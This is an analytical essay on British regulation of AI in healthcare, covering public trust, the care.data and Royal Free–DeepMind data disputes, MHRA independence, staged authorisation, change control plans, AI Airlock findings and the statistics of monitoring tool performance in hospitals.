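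ai@cam held a public dialogue of its own in 2024, and it reports hearing consistently in such dialogues that people want to keep humans in control. The Health Foundation reached much the same result when it reviewed 32 earlier British studies, in which human oversight was the condition that came up most consistently. Since surveys and workshops have different faults, their agreement is fairly good evidence of what people say they want.

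### Do people act on the conditions they state?

O'Neill doubted in her Reith Lectures that Britain had the crisis of trust that pollsters reported, because people carried on relying on the professions and institutions they said they did not trust. In the Ipsos poll, for example, many people, especially younger ones, already use consumer chatbots for health advice, yet trust them much less than traditional sources. This is not necessarily inconsistent, since someone may reasonably consult a source they only half believe, but their answer about trust would be a poor guide to whether they use it.

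Stated intentions are weak predictors of behaviour in other fields too. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, and found that a medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. An extra difficulty with studies of AI in healthcare is that most of those in the Health Foundation's review asked about hypothetical situations, so participants had nothing at stake.

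Hospital patients seldom get the chance to act on their conditions for accepting AI. A person having a stroke does not ask whether software will help read the scan, and is unlikely to be offered a choice. Every stroke unit in England could adopt such software without finding out whether its patients approved. The spread of a tool in the NHS is therefore not evidence that the public trusts it, and low public trust need not slow its adoption.

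A screening programme could test whether distrust of AI reduces attendance by telling a random half of the women it invites that AI will help to read their mammograms, and the other half that two human readers will do it as usual. If attendance were the same in both groups, distrust would not be keeping women away at this stage. Lower attendance in the group told about AI, particularly among poorer women, would support ai@cam's argument much more strongly than any survey.

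People also seem to base their trust in an AI tool on who provides it instead of on evidence about the tool. The Ipsos respondents trusted AI far more if it came through the NHS or a health professional. This is sensible, since few patients can assess an algorithm, but it complicates ai@cam's hope that they will gain confidence from safeguards "that they understand". Most will rely on a doctor, who relies on the hospital, which relies partly on the regulator. If any of them has not checked the tool properly, the patient's trust will be misplaced and she will have no way of knowing.

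The conditions patients set may matter more when people learn about a project they dislike and have a way to stop it. Two disputes over NHS data show the difference.

### care.data

NHS England's care.data programme, announced in 2013, was meant to copy information from GP records across England into a central database and link it with hospital records. Researchers, health planners and some companies could then apply to use it. This could have brought real benefits because GP records, unlike hospital records alone, show what happens to patients over decades.

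In January 2014 NHS England began sending households a leaflet about the benefits of sharing information. It did not mention the care.data programme by name or include a form for opting out. A BBC poll the next month found that fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. GPs' leaders objected that patients did not know enough about the programme, and NHS England postponed it for six months. Newspapers then reported that a society of actuaries had obtained 13 years of hospital data and used it to help insurers refine their prices, which gave patients who had worried about commercial use a good reason for their concern.

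The delay lasted much longer than six months. More than a million people registered objections. The government closed the programme in July 2016, after Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, reviewed how the NHS protected data and sought consent. In 2018 the NHS introduced a national opt-out, a simpler way for patients to stop it from using their confidential information for research and planning.

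In May 2021 NHS Digital, the body then responsible for health data, announced another central collection of GP records, due to start that July. Again, many patients first heard about it from critics. More than a million people opted out in June alone, and the government postponed it indefinitely.

So lost trust did stop something here twice. These cases are also the best British support for ai@cam's remark about PR, since a leaflet about benefits failed where clear limits on commercial use might have succeeded. By O'Neill's standard, much of the distrust was well placed, because NHS bodies had not been fully open about who was getting the data, which a better leaflet could not have fixed.

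But some research continued. In 2020 a team led by the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine built OpenSAFELY, a system for studying GP records during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers sent their programs to the computers that already held the records, and got back only summary results. The team also published its code and a log of every analysis. Its first major study used the records of 17 million adults to examine who was most likely to die of COVID-19.

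OpenSAFELY had emergency legal powers behind it, and a frightened public may have been readier to accept it. Even so, it suggests that the earlier failures were partly due to design. Under care.data, patients were asked to trust every organisation that might receive their data. OpenSAFELY reduced the number of people patients had to trust and let outsiders check what those people did.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

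In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, the British AI company that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden and often preventable kidney failure. Streams applied a standard NHS formula, not AI, and sent the result to a doctor's phone.

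The Royal Free hospital gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom would never have a kidney injury. Patients learned about this, if at all, after *New Scientist* revealed the extent of the agreement in 2016. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner ruled that the hospital had broken data protection law because patients had not been told enough about the use of their records and would not have expected it. The Commissioner required the hospital to sign an undertaking to correct this, but did not fine it or order it to stop using the app.

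The Royal Free carried on using Streams. Other hospital trusts signed agreements with DeepMind after the controversy began, including Imperial College Healthcare in December 2016. An evaluation at the Royal Free, published in 2019, found that staff missed fewer cases of kidney injury and treated patients at lower cost. It found no clear improvement in the rate of kidney recovery. Google took over DeepMind's health team that year and withdrew the app in 2021. A claim on behalf of the 1.6 million patients failed in the Court of Appeal in December 2024.

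The company withdrew Streams several years after the row, as it reorganised its health work, and nothing in this sequence suggests that public distrust was the reason. The row may have held back innovation elsewhere if other hospitals avoided useful partnerships for fear of similar headlines, but nobody can count partnerships that were never attempted.

The outcomes most likely differed because of who could refuse. NHS England needed GPs to release their patients' records, and the patients could opt out. Streams needed one hospital to sign a contract, and the hospital's patients did not know there was anything to refuse. Distrust blocks a project when the people who feel it have some control over something the project needs.

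This complicates the claim that trust is a precondition for innovation. Building medical AI often requires large collections of patient records, like care.data, so lost trust can hold it back for years. Using a finished tool inside a hospital is more like Streams, and distrust may have little effect on it. Trustworthy institutions still matter in that case, because patients need more protection if they cannot refuse. But it would be wrong to tell ministers that innovation will fail without such institutions.

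### Can one regulator promote and police?

The MHRA has to judge products while the government hopes for more of them. According to the MHRA, the Commission's mission combined three aims: safe and effective technology for patients, the government's ambition to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and rules that attract investment. Lawrence Tallon, the agency's chief executive, said in *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* that he wanted regulation "to move at the pace of innovation", and spoke of making the UK a global hub for investment in health technology. *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (Bone, 2026) quotes the government's October 2026 announcement, which promised an approach that "supports innovation while maintaining patient safety".

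Tallon's predecessor, June Raine, described the change more bluntly in a 2022 lecture at Oxford, saying that the pandemic had helped to turn the MHRA from a "watchdog" into an "enabler". She had good reason to be proud of the period, since the agency reviewed vaccine data as they came in and was the first in the West to authorise a COVID-19 vaccine. But critics took the phrase to suggest that the MHRA was no longer acting as a watchdog.

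Governments have often regretted asking one body to both promote and regulate an industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics doubted it could do both. Britain's Ministry of Agriculture looked after both farmers' interests and food safety during the BSE crisis. In 2000 the government moved food safety to a new Food Standards Agency, which does not report to an agriculture minister. An official whose job is to help an industry grow has a reason to hope that worrying evidence is wrong, and may ask for more evidence before acting.

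These examples are a biased sample, because people remember the combined agencies that failed. The risk also depends on what "promoting" involves. Publishing clear guidance and answering applications promptly helps companies without giving the regulator a stake in whether a product is approved. Stern's work on the FDA suggests that such help can save months without lowering the standard. A target for investment, or for the number of AI products in the NHS, is more dangerous, because rejecting a product would make the regulator's own target harder to meet.

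The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 ranks the aims of device regulation. Ministers who change the regulations must make safeguarding public health their overarching objective. They must also consider the safety and availability of devices, and whether the UK is likely to seem a favourable place to develop and supply them. Attracting investment is therefore legally subordinate to protecting public health. But the MHRA is an executive agency of a government department, and its leaders know what ministers want. In January 2025, ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth replaced the chair of another regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, with a former head of Amazon's British business.

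### Who pays the regulator

Industry fees are another common complaint. The journalist Maryanne Demasi reported in *The BMJ* in 2022 that these fees made up 86 per cent of the MHRA's funding for drug regulation, compared with 65 per cent at the FDA. Critics argue that an agency will be reluctant to upset the companies that pay for it.

The usual answer is that a company pays the fee whether or not its product passes. That removes the crudest incentive to approve products, but leaves others. An agency that competes with foreign regulators for applications may want a reputation for being easy to deal with. Fees may also come with deadlines. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and the agency has had target dates for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter, who also worked on the model of approval and confidence, found with colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved just before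 the deadline later had more serious safety problems than those approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data. If Carpenter is right, the pressure to decide by a fixed date caused these problems, and an agency funded entirely by taxpayers could face the same pressure.

The figure for drug regulation is also a poor guide to AI, because the MHRA has traditionally relied much more on government money for its work on devices. The conflict of interest is more direct at the approved bodies that assess riskier devices, since manufacturers pay them and can choose between them. An approved body known for strictness might lose customers, although the MHRA can withdraw its designation if its standards fall too low.

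Too little money may be a bigger danger than money from the wrong source. The Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advised ministers on new technology, recommended a long-term funding commitment so that the MHRA could build and run a good system for medical AI. In the UK government's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, ministers accepted this only "in principle" and said they would take account of all the agency's functions. A trustworthy regulator must be competent, and an agency without enough engineers and statisticians cannot judge AI competently, however independent it is.

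### The Cumberlege review

The most serious evidence against the MHRA comes from patients. In 2018 the government asked Julia Cumberlege, a Conservative peer and former health minister, to examine how the health system had responded to reports of harm from three medical products: Primodos, a hormone-based pregnancy test used until the 1970s; sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm a baby in the womb; and pelvic mesh, an implant that left some women in severe pain.

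Cumberlege's review, *First Do No Harm* (2020), described a system that was "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive". Patients had spent years, in some cases decades, trying to get anyone to take their reports seriously. She concluded that the MHRA needed substantial revision, particularly in how it regulated devices and handled reports of harm. She also wanted it to make patients an integral part of its work.

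In these cases, the system was bad at recognising a pattern in complaints and acting on it. It would have to do this well if it let AI products into hospitals sooner and relied on monitoring them there. Excessive enthusiasm for innovation had little to do with the failures, as all three products were old by the time of the review. Health professionals who replied to the call for evidence raised a related worry about monitoring, saying that they and their colleagues under-report safety incidents, partly because of their workload.

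Denniston and Hughes seem to accept the burden of proof, writing in their foreword to the Commission's report, which the MHRA published, that trust "must be earned". The MHRA has changed since 2020, and it would be unfair to assume that it would repeat the mistakes over mesh. But a patient who knows this history is entitled to ask for evidence of the change, and accepting 44 recommendations does not yet provide it.

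### How independent was the Commission?

Tallon welcomed the Commission's report as "authoritative and independent", but his agency, the MHRA, had set up the Commission, run its secretariat and overseen its research, and he had chaired one of the working groups. The commissioners then recommended stronger powers for the MHRA. The agency may well need those powers, but an outside inquiry such as Cumberlege's would have been better placed to examine whether it was the right body to hold them.

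Companies had less power over the Commission than some early coverage implied. Law (2025), in *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS*, reported that the Commission would include experts from Microsoft and Google. The MHRA lists no employee of either company among the 12 core members. Google instead sat on the Technology Working Group, which gave advice but did not make the recommendations.

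Industry still had good access. The Association of British HealthTech Industries, a trade body for device makers, contributed to the same working group and praised the result in the MHRA's press release. Philips, which makes scanners and medical software, also sat on the group, and the press release quotes its patient safety lead on the value of real-world evidence. techUK says it engaged closely with Denniston and Tallon over the year. It also helped run a discussion for eight organisations, mostly AI companies, about monitoring products and who should be liable for harm.

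A regulator that refused to talk to companies would write bad rules, because they know things about the technology that nobody else does. The risk comes from unequal participation. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for a year, while the 26 people in the National Voices workshops each spent two hours online. The final recommendations do not look like the work of a commission captured by industry, though. techUK had complained that too much AI counts as a medical device, yet the commissioners want closer scrutiny of some products that companies now assess for themselves. HTN reports that they also propose fines for manufacturers that break the law.

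Neil Lawrence's position shows how hard it is to find an expert without industry connections. He is DeepMind Professor at Cambridge, a post the university created with a gift from DeepMind, and the MHRA's membership page also lists him as chief scientist at a company, Trent AI. Holding a chair that a company once paid for is different from working for that company. But Google, which owns DeepMind, had a seat on the group that Lawrence chaired, and patients who remember the Royal Free case might reasonably want to know about the connection.

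ai@cam did not mention in its commentary that Lawrence, its own chair, had been a commissioner. The connection was no secret, but a reader who came across only the commentary would have taken it for an outside view from a leading university, and a single sentence would have prevented that.

ai@cam's praise for the report is unsurprising for another reason. Lawrence, Neff and colleagues, in *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, had already called for policymakers to involve the people affected throughout the making of a policy. Jessica Montgomery, ai@cam's director, was among those who signed that paper. The Commission worked in broadly the way they had recommended.

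### What the safeguards are worth

The Commission's defenders can point to safeguards. The report declares interests in Annex B, so readers can look for connections of this kind, and the commissioners and working group members were unpaid. Publishing interests is better than hiding them, but it does not remove them, and it can make biased advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Guessing the value of coins is very different from writing a public report, but the experiment suggests that declaring interests may not be enough to prevent bias.

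Hughes's appointment as deputy chair is a more substantial answer. She was the first Patient Safety Commissioner, a post created because Cumberlege recommended it. In the MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) she describes her role as making sure that patients' voices are "heard and acted on" as technologies such as AI arrive. She has been willing to press ministers, recommending in 2024 that they compensate patients harmed by valproate and mesh.

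As a member who signed the recommendations, however, Hughes will find it harder to criticise them from outside if they go wrong. Her office may also become less separate from the regulator. In July 2025 Penny Dash, who had reviewed England's patient safety bodies for the government, recommended that the MHRA host it. A commissioner can remain independent of her host, as many ombudsmen do, but patients harmed by a device that the MHRA had failed to act on would have reason to want more separation.

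Stronger enforcement powers address a different worry, that an enabling regulator will be unable to enforce its rules. They are useful only if the MHRA uses them. A regulator that could fine companies but never did would look stricter than it was, and people might trust it more than they should.

Publishing safety data may do the most to help people judge for themselves. The searchable safety record that the Commission wants for AI devices would build on the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which show the suspected side effects people have reported for each medicine. Journalists, researchers and patient groups could use it to check whether the regulator had missed something. Campaigners had to do this for mesh without much data.

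The MHRA would need to present the incident numbers carefully. Suppose hospitals report 40 incidents with one tool and four with another. The first tool may be more dangerous, or hospitals may have scanned 20 times as many patients with it, or its users may be more conscientious about reporting. Without the number of patients and some idea of how much goes unreported, a worried patient could easily avoid the safer tool. O'Neill has long warned that publishing information does not help people who cannot assess it. For the searchable record to be worth having, the MHRA would have to publish how widely hospitals use each tool, which it can do only if hospitals report their usage.

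## Evaluation: from a single approval to staged authorisation and monitoring

The Commission hopes to reconcile speed with safety by letting some products into use sooner and doing more of the checking afterwards. An approved body now judges a riskier device mostly on evidence from trials and laboratory tests. Under the new scheme, a product could be authorised for wider use based on its results in the NHS.

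Staged authorisation would test products in working hospitals, because no laboratory can reproduce the conditions in all of them. Some patients would therefore be exposed to a product before its evaluation is finished.

### Learner plates for new models

The MHRA's press release compares staged authorisation to "L-plates", the red letters that learner drivers in Britain must display. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, new models would be used under close supervision until their performance in real use justified fuller authorisation. The press release promises patients "world-first access", whereas MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026), a summary by a regulatory news service, presents the same proposal as a restriction. Both descriptions are fair, because a tool that would have waited for full approval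 arrives sooner, but in fewer hospitals.

The press release and HTN's longer account of the recommendations give the outline of the scheme but no numbers or deadlines.

| Question | What the Commission proposes | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the product? | Healthcare providers that can show enough AI readiness | Who judges readiness, and by what standard |
| Under what limits? | Close supervision and extra risk controls | How many sites and patients, and whether a clinician checks every result |
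| What evidence do they gather? | Safety and performance in real use | What to compare the product with, and who analyses the data |
| What leads to wider use? | Evidence good enough for full authorisation | The pass mark and the time allowed |
| What leads to withdrawal? | Stronger MHRA powers over products that fall short | What triggers a halt, and who pays for a replacement |

Some of these gaps go back to the Commission's own discussions. In March 2026 the commissioners considered accrediting hospitals in tiers and giving the most capable earlier access to new AI. The MHRA's minutes record that the chair, Denniston, said the idea was meant to stimulate discussion and was not under active development. Members agreed that somebody first had to define "AI readiness" and "novel" AI. They did not want early access to reduce the manufacturer's responsibilities, and they asked for a quick way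 to settle disputes so that long court cases would not interrupt patients' access.

The definition of "novel" will determine which products take the staged route. If companies may choose between staged and ordinary authorisation, those with strong evidence will probably go straight for full approval, and those with weak evidence will prefer the staged route. Products offered to hospitals in the scheme would then be worse, on average, than those in the market as a whole. The MHRA could prevent this by reserving the route for products whose remaining uncertainties only real use can resolve.

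There is no staged authorisation scheme to join yet. In the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), ministers promise only to explore staged pathways.

### Agreeing updates in advance

The proposal on updates is further along. A manufacturer would write a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what test result would stop a change from going ahead. Once the approved body accepted the plan, the manufacturer could make those changes without a new assessment each time. The FDA has had the legal power to accept such plans since December 2022.

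NHS England tried the idea on Safe Summarisation, a tool that uses a large language model to summarise patients' notes. Templeman-Coleman (2026), in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, says the aim was to allow faster and more frequent updates. The plan covered changes to the model's instructions, its reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), each change had its own trigger, evidence requirements and human sign-off. Staff tracked how often the tool invented facts or left things out, and an update could go ahead only if it passed checks on the same measures.

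The hardest question was whether a plan can cover replacing the underlying model. NHS England's plan did, and classed the change as minor or major depending on how closely the new model was related to the old one. However, the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in a February 2026 workshop thought even a new version of the same model would usually fall outside a plan. AI companies release new language models every few months and retire old ones, so a plan that excludes replacements leaves out the update that makers of these tools will need most. But if a plan includes them, an approved body has to accept a model that does not exist yet, based on the tests it will have to pass.

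Participants agreed that a plan could not cover a new intended purpose or a higher risk class, and that extending a tool from adults to children would probably need reassessment. The size of a technical change was a poor guide to its importance. For example, if DeepX AI's tool for assessing suspicious skin lesions no longer needed a clinician to confirm its results, the algorithm would be the same but the risk could be quite different.

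Small changes can also add up. If a plan allows any update that raises the share of missed cancers by no more than 0.3 percentage points, ten updates could take a tool from missing 5 per cent to missing 8 per cent without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the one the approved body originally assessed, instead of with the previous version, would prevent this. The workshop participants wanted plans to track cumulative change and to state when a hospital should go back to an earlier version. They doubted that hospitals could always go back to working without AI, because staffing and routines would have changed.

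When Healthcare Today reported on 28 October, the MHRA had not yet published its draft guidance on managing changes, which is due by the end of December 2026. Draft regulations published earlier in the year would give change plans a legal basis, but only for products that an approved body oversees. Makers of self-declared Class I software would gain nothing from a plan, because nobody outside the company assesses their updates. The new controls would therefore not cover the products whose risks the Commission considers least understood, unless some of those products move to a higher class.

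### Moving software out of Class I

The MHRA will begin consulting on classification in 2027. Before the Commission existed, Taylor Wessing had reported an MHRA plan to move software up from Class I. The European Union made this change in its 2017 law, which puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or above. It then gave existing products until the end of 2028 to comply.

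A British product that moved from Class I to Class IIa would need a certificate from an approved body, so the company would have to pay for an assessment and might have to wait for it. If hundreds of products moved on the same day, the backlog could keep good ones off the market for reasons unrelated to their safety. The Commission wants to spare truly low-risk software from this change, and it would make sense to move the riskiest products first.

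Even a well-classified product can deteriorate, so the Commission also wants manufacturers to report on performance more often and to have a clear way to report a decline, and it would improve the Yellow Card scheme. These reports could feed the public safety database, which would otherwise contain mostly incidents noticed by chance.

ABHI, the trade body for device makers, explained to the MHRA why incident reports are not enough for software. A broken implant leaves visible damage, but software harms patients indirectly, through misleading results or staff who trust it too much, and there may be no "smoking gun". ABHI also described enforcement among self-declared products as "especially low-visibility" and argued that regulation cannot keep competition fair without credible enforcement. Trade bodies do not usually ask for enforcement, but ABHI's members lose sales when a rival skips the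 compliance work that they have paid for.

The MHRA can already suspend sales of an unsafe device or prosecute its maker. Fines would give it an option between a warning letter and a court case. Whether they deter companies depends on the chance of being caught. If a company saves £200,000 by neglecting its clinical evaluation and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, it can expect to profit unless the fine is at least £4 million. If better reporting raised the chance to 50 per cent, a fine of £400,000 would be enough. The MHRA would have to fine companies for hiding a decline in performance but not for reporting one; otherwise, companies would stop checking for declines.

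### What AI Airlock has found

The MHRA has been testing some of these ideas with developers in AI Airlock. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. When the MHRA announced the five technologies chosen for it, it said that selection "does not constitute a regulatory approval". According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, 11 innovators took part in the first two phases, seven of them in the second, so one of the original five seems to have dropped out.

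The second phase ran until March 2026. The MHRA chose its seven products from 51 applicants, and some of the products took part only in simulated exercises. One finding was that a tool built on a language model can drift beyond its intended purpose if nothing actively restrains it, even when nobody has changed its design. Another was that clinicians may check a tool less carefully as they get used to it, so a safeguard that works at first may later stop working.

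Other findings show how hard it is to measure performance. Octopath, a tool that examines tissue samples, reportedly found 32 per cent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. An evaluator who treated the pathologists' counts as correct would have marked these as errors. Overall, Octopath detected about 91 per cent of what it should have, but the figure varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients changed, so a regulator who looked at a single week might have wrongly concluded that the tool was getting worse.

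Woodnewton, an outside research agency, found that participants were satisfied with the second phase and mainly wanted it to produce clearer guidance. This is a reasonable assessment of the programme as a forum for discussion, but not evidence that patients are safer. Airlock is also small. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) gives its budget as £1.2 million a year until 2029, which pays for regulatory research but could not fund a supervised launch for every new product.

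The third phase concentrates on post-market surveillance, and the MHRA planned to choose the first participants in November 2026. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) reports that the agency is also planning a Centre for AI and Digital Health and has formed partnerships with NHS London and a large Manchester hospital trust. Working on surveillance first is sensible, because staged authorisation would be reckless before the MHRA knew how to monitor the products it allowed onto the market.

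### How many patients it takes to notice a problem

Suppose a tool that reads scans used to miss 5 per cent of cancers and now misses 8 per cent, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner. To find out how long this takes to show in the figures, the hospital has to choose how often it will tolerate a false alarm, say 5 per cent of the time, and how sure it wants to be of catching a real rise, say 80 per cent. Statisticians call the second figure power. The standard formula then gives the number of patients needed:

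n = [1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)]² ÷ (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 380

The 1.645 comes from the tolerance for false alarms and the 0.842 from the power. The two square roots measure how much the results vary by chance, one at the old rate and the other at the new rate.

All 380 must be patients who have cancer, because a tool cannot miss a cancer in someone who does not have one. The tool would miss 19 of their cancers at the old rate and about 30 at the new one. Chance alone could produce 23 or 24, so the hospital should raise the alarm only if it finds more than about 26 missed cancers. If 1 per cent of the people scanned have cancer, the hospital has to scan about 38,000 people to reach 380.

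| Rise in missed cancers | Patients with cancer needed | People scanned | One hospital, 10,000 scans a year | Twenty such hospitals together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 8% | 380 | 38,000 | Nearly 4 years | 10 weeks |
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 15,000 | 18 months | 4 weeks |
| 5% to 15% | 43 | 4,300 | 5 months | 8 days |

A single hospital can detect a severe drop in the tool's performance within months, but a moderate decline could go undetected for as long as the product is in use. Pooling data across hospitals also protects far more patients. If all 20 hospitals had the same problem and each waited for its own 380 cancers, the tool would miss about 230 more cancers than at the old rate before every hospital had enough data, compared with about 11 more if they pooled their data.

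The times in the table are optimistic. They assume that somebody finds out immediately which patients had cancer, but a missed tumour may not be discovered until a year or two later, after the patient develops symptoms. They also assume that the old miss rate was known exactly. A hospital that had to estimate it from its own records would need about 830 patients with cancer before the change and another 830 after it.

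Pooling can also hide a local fault. If the tool deteriorates in only one of the 20 hospitals, the combined miss rate rises from 5 per cent to 5.15 per cent, and detecting that would take about 132,000 patients with cancer, or 66 years. So analysts have to look at each hospital as well as the total. But if they test the 20 hospitals separately and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each, they have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each time.

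The same arithmetic applies to subgroups of patients. If 5 per cent of those scanned belong to an ethnic group for which the tool works badly, all 20 hospitals together will see only as many cancers in that group as one hospital sees among all its patients, so they will need nearly four years to confirm the problem. DeepX AI's developers raised a version of this problem in the Airlock workshop, because British skin images include too few patients with darker skin. For rare inherited eye diseases, the subject of another Airlock case, there may never be enough patients to monitor a tool this way.

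Hospitals can also monitor quicker signals, such as the share of scans that the tool flags. If that share halved overnight, the hospital would notice within weeks. Such a change can prompt an investigation, but the hospital can't tell from it alone whether the tool is missing more disease, because the mix of patients may have changed.

### What happened with medicines

For more than 30 years, medicines regulators have approved some products early and asked for the rest of the evidence later. The FDA created its accelerated approval route in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. The route lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company then runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit.

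Two groups examined the same 93 uses of cancer drugs approved this way up to 2017 and drew different conclusions. In 2018 FDA staff reported that companies had confirmed the benefit of 51, after a median of 3.4 years, and that five had been taken off the market. The rest were still unresolved. A year later Bishal Gyawali, Spencer Hey and Aaron Kesselheim found that the confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19 of the 93. Many of the others had counted as confirmed because of another indirect measure, or sometimes the same one used for the original approval.

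A later study by Ian Liu, Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) followed 46 cancer drug approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in 20 cases, yet the FDA had converted 29 to full approval. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were unresolved.

Confirmatory trials were often late as well. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory trials, and for 35 of these the trials had passed their original completion date. A European Medicines Agency review of the first ten years of its conditional approval route found that 11 of 30 medicines had moved to standard approval, while 17 were still conditional. Taking a drug off the market can take years even when the evidence against it is clear. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth,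 in 2011. A large trial reported in 2019 found that it did not work, but it stayed on sale until 2023.

Defenders of early approval can fairly reply that most of the unfinished American trials were not overdue. A trial that measures survival takes a long time, and its result is hard to interpret when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug. Some of the drugs were also very effective. Imatinib, which turned a fatal leukaemia into a condition that most patients live with for decades, received early approval in 2001, and more patients would have died if the FDA had waited for complete evidence. In December 2022 Congress dealt with the worst delays by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and by making it quicker to withdraw approval.

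Confirmatory trials were delayed mainly because a company with early approval could already sell to every eligible patient at full price, so a trial could only cost it money or lose it the market. Staged authorisation might avoid this, because a company restricted to a few hospitals needs good evidence to expand. The limits would have to be tight, since a company whose first stage covered half the NHS would have little reason to hurry towards the second. An expiry date would also help, because without one a company could stay at the first stage indefinitely.

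Accuracy can mislead regulators about an AI tool much as tumour shrinkage can mislead them about a cancer drug. A tool can find more small cancers without helping anybody live longer, and hospitals will find it much easier to record its accuracy than what happened to the patients. If the MHRA grants full authorisation on accuracy alone, it may repeat the FDA's experience even if it meets every deadline. The moral case for accepting uncertainty is also weaker for many AI tools. People with a fatal leukaemia had few alternatives in 2001, but a patient who would otherwise have an experienced radiologist read their scan has a good one.

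### Who takes the early risk

Staged authorisation eases the trade-off between speed and safety but does not remove it. The tool in the earlier example about delay prevents 200 harms a year if it is good and causes 300 if it is bad. If only hospitals with 5 per cent of the patients use it for a year, a bad tool causes 15 harms instead of 300, but a good one prevents only 10, so patients elsewhere still suffer the other 190. On these numbers, a restricted launch is much closer to waiting than to a full launch. Unlike waiting, though, it can reveal faults that no review before sale would have found.

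A larger first stage would expose more patients at any one time but reveal a problem sooner. Five hospitals of the size in the table would together see 500 cancers a year and need about nine months to detect a rise from 5 to 8 per cent. One hospital would need nearly four years, and during that time every other hospital would go without a tool that might be good.

The choice of hospitals matters as much as their number. The Commission would start with those that are ready for AI, which is safer for their patients. But these hospitals are likely to have specialists who notice the tool's mistakes and engineers who fix its connections to other systems, so some of the good results will be due to these staff rather than the tool. A tool that passes there may fail in a hospital without them. A later stage in ordinary hospitals, before full authorisation, would test this.

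This scheme fits the Cambridge argument better than any other part of the reform. ai@cam credits the Commission with showing how a good regulatory framework creates the conditions for innovation. A restricted launch needs a regulator to set limits, hospitals to supervise and analysts to judge the results. But the product needs special permission only because the law would otherwise bar it, so the scheme is better evidence that well-designed regulation is beneficial than that innovation is impossible without it.

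The first patients would have less protection than volunteers in a drug trial. A volunteer consents to a study that an ethics committee has approved, and the sponsor of a commercial trial in Britain normally promises compensation for injury without proof of fault. A patient whose scan goes through a provisionally authorised tool may be told that AI was involved, but the Commission has not proposed asking for her consent to an experiment. It wants redress for patients whose care falls below a reasonable standard. That may not help her if the tool misses her tumour, because the hospital could have met every condition of the authorisation and given care that a court would call reasonable. Companies that gain from early access could pay for a first-stage compensation fund, which would cover patients like her.

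## Deployment: what hospitals need before AI can work in them

ai@cam argues that once AI is part of an organisation, its safety "becomes an organisational problem". It is not enough to ask whether a model is safe. A hospital must also ask whether the system "is being used safely, here, by these people, for this purpose", ai@cam writes. A regulator can judge a model once for the whole country, but each hospital has to judge its own use of it, and the answer may change when it buys a new scanner or loses an experienced nurse.

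An eye-screening project in Thailand illustrates the point. Google built an AI system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In a 2019 study that used stored photographs of Thai patients, the system found about 97 per cent of the cases that needed a specialist, while human graders found about 74 per cent. In a study published in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed nurses using the system in 11 Thai clinics.

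Many of the clinics had no room that the nurses could darken, so some photographs came out too dim or blurred. The system's designers had sensibly set it to reject poor images, and it rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 it received in the first six months. A patient whose photograph failed was supposed to see a specialist, which could mean a day off work and a long journey, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. Some nurses began to discourage patients from taking part.

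The algorithm was not the main problem. In a larger study at nine Thai sites, published in 2022, it was about 95 per cent accurate, and eye specialists checked its results while patients waited. Earlier tests had missed the problems because they used stored photographs, which do not depend on a clinic's curtains or internet connection. Clinical trials can miss such problems too. The BMJ editorial *Regulating AI in healthcare* notes that small trials may fix staffing levels and record-keeping in their protocols, so their conditions do not match those in a busy hospital.

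### Dividing the work

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England without assigning blame, supports the Commission's model, in which manufacturers, providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, said in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that managing the safety of AI "is not the responsibility of any one organisation".

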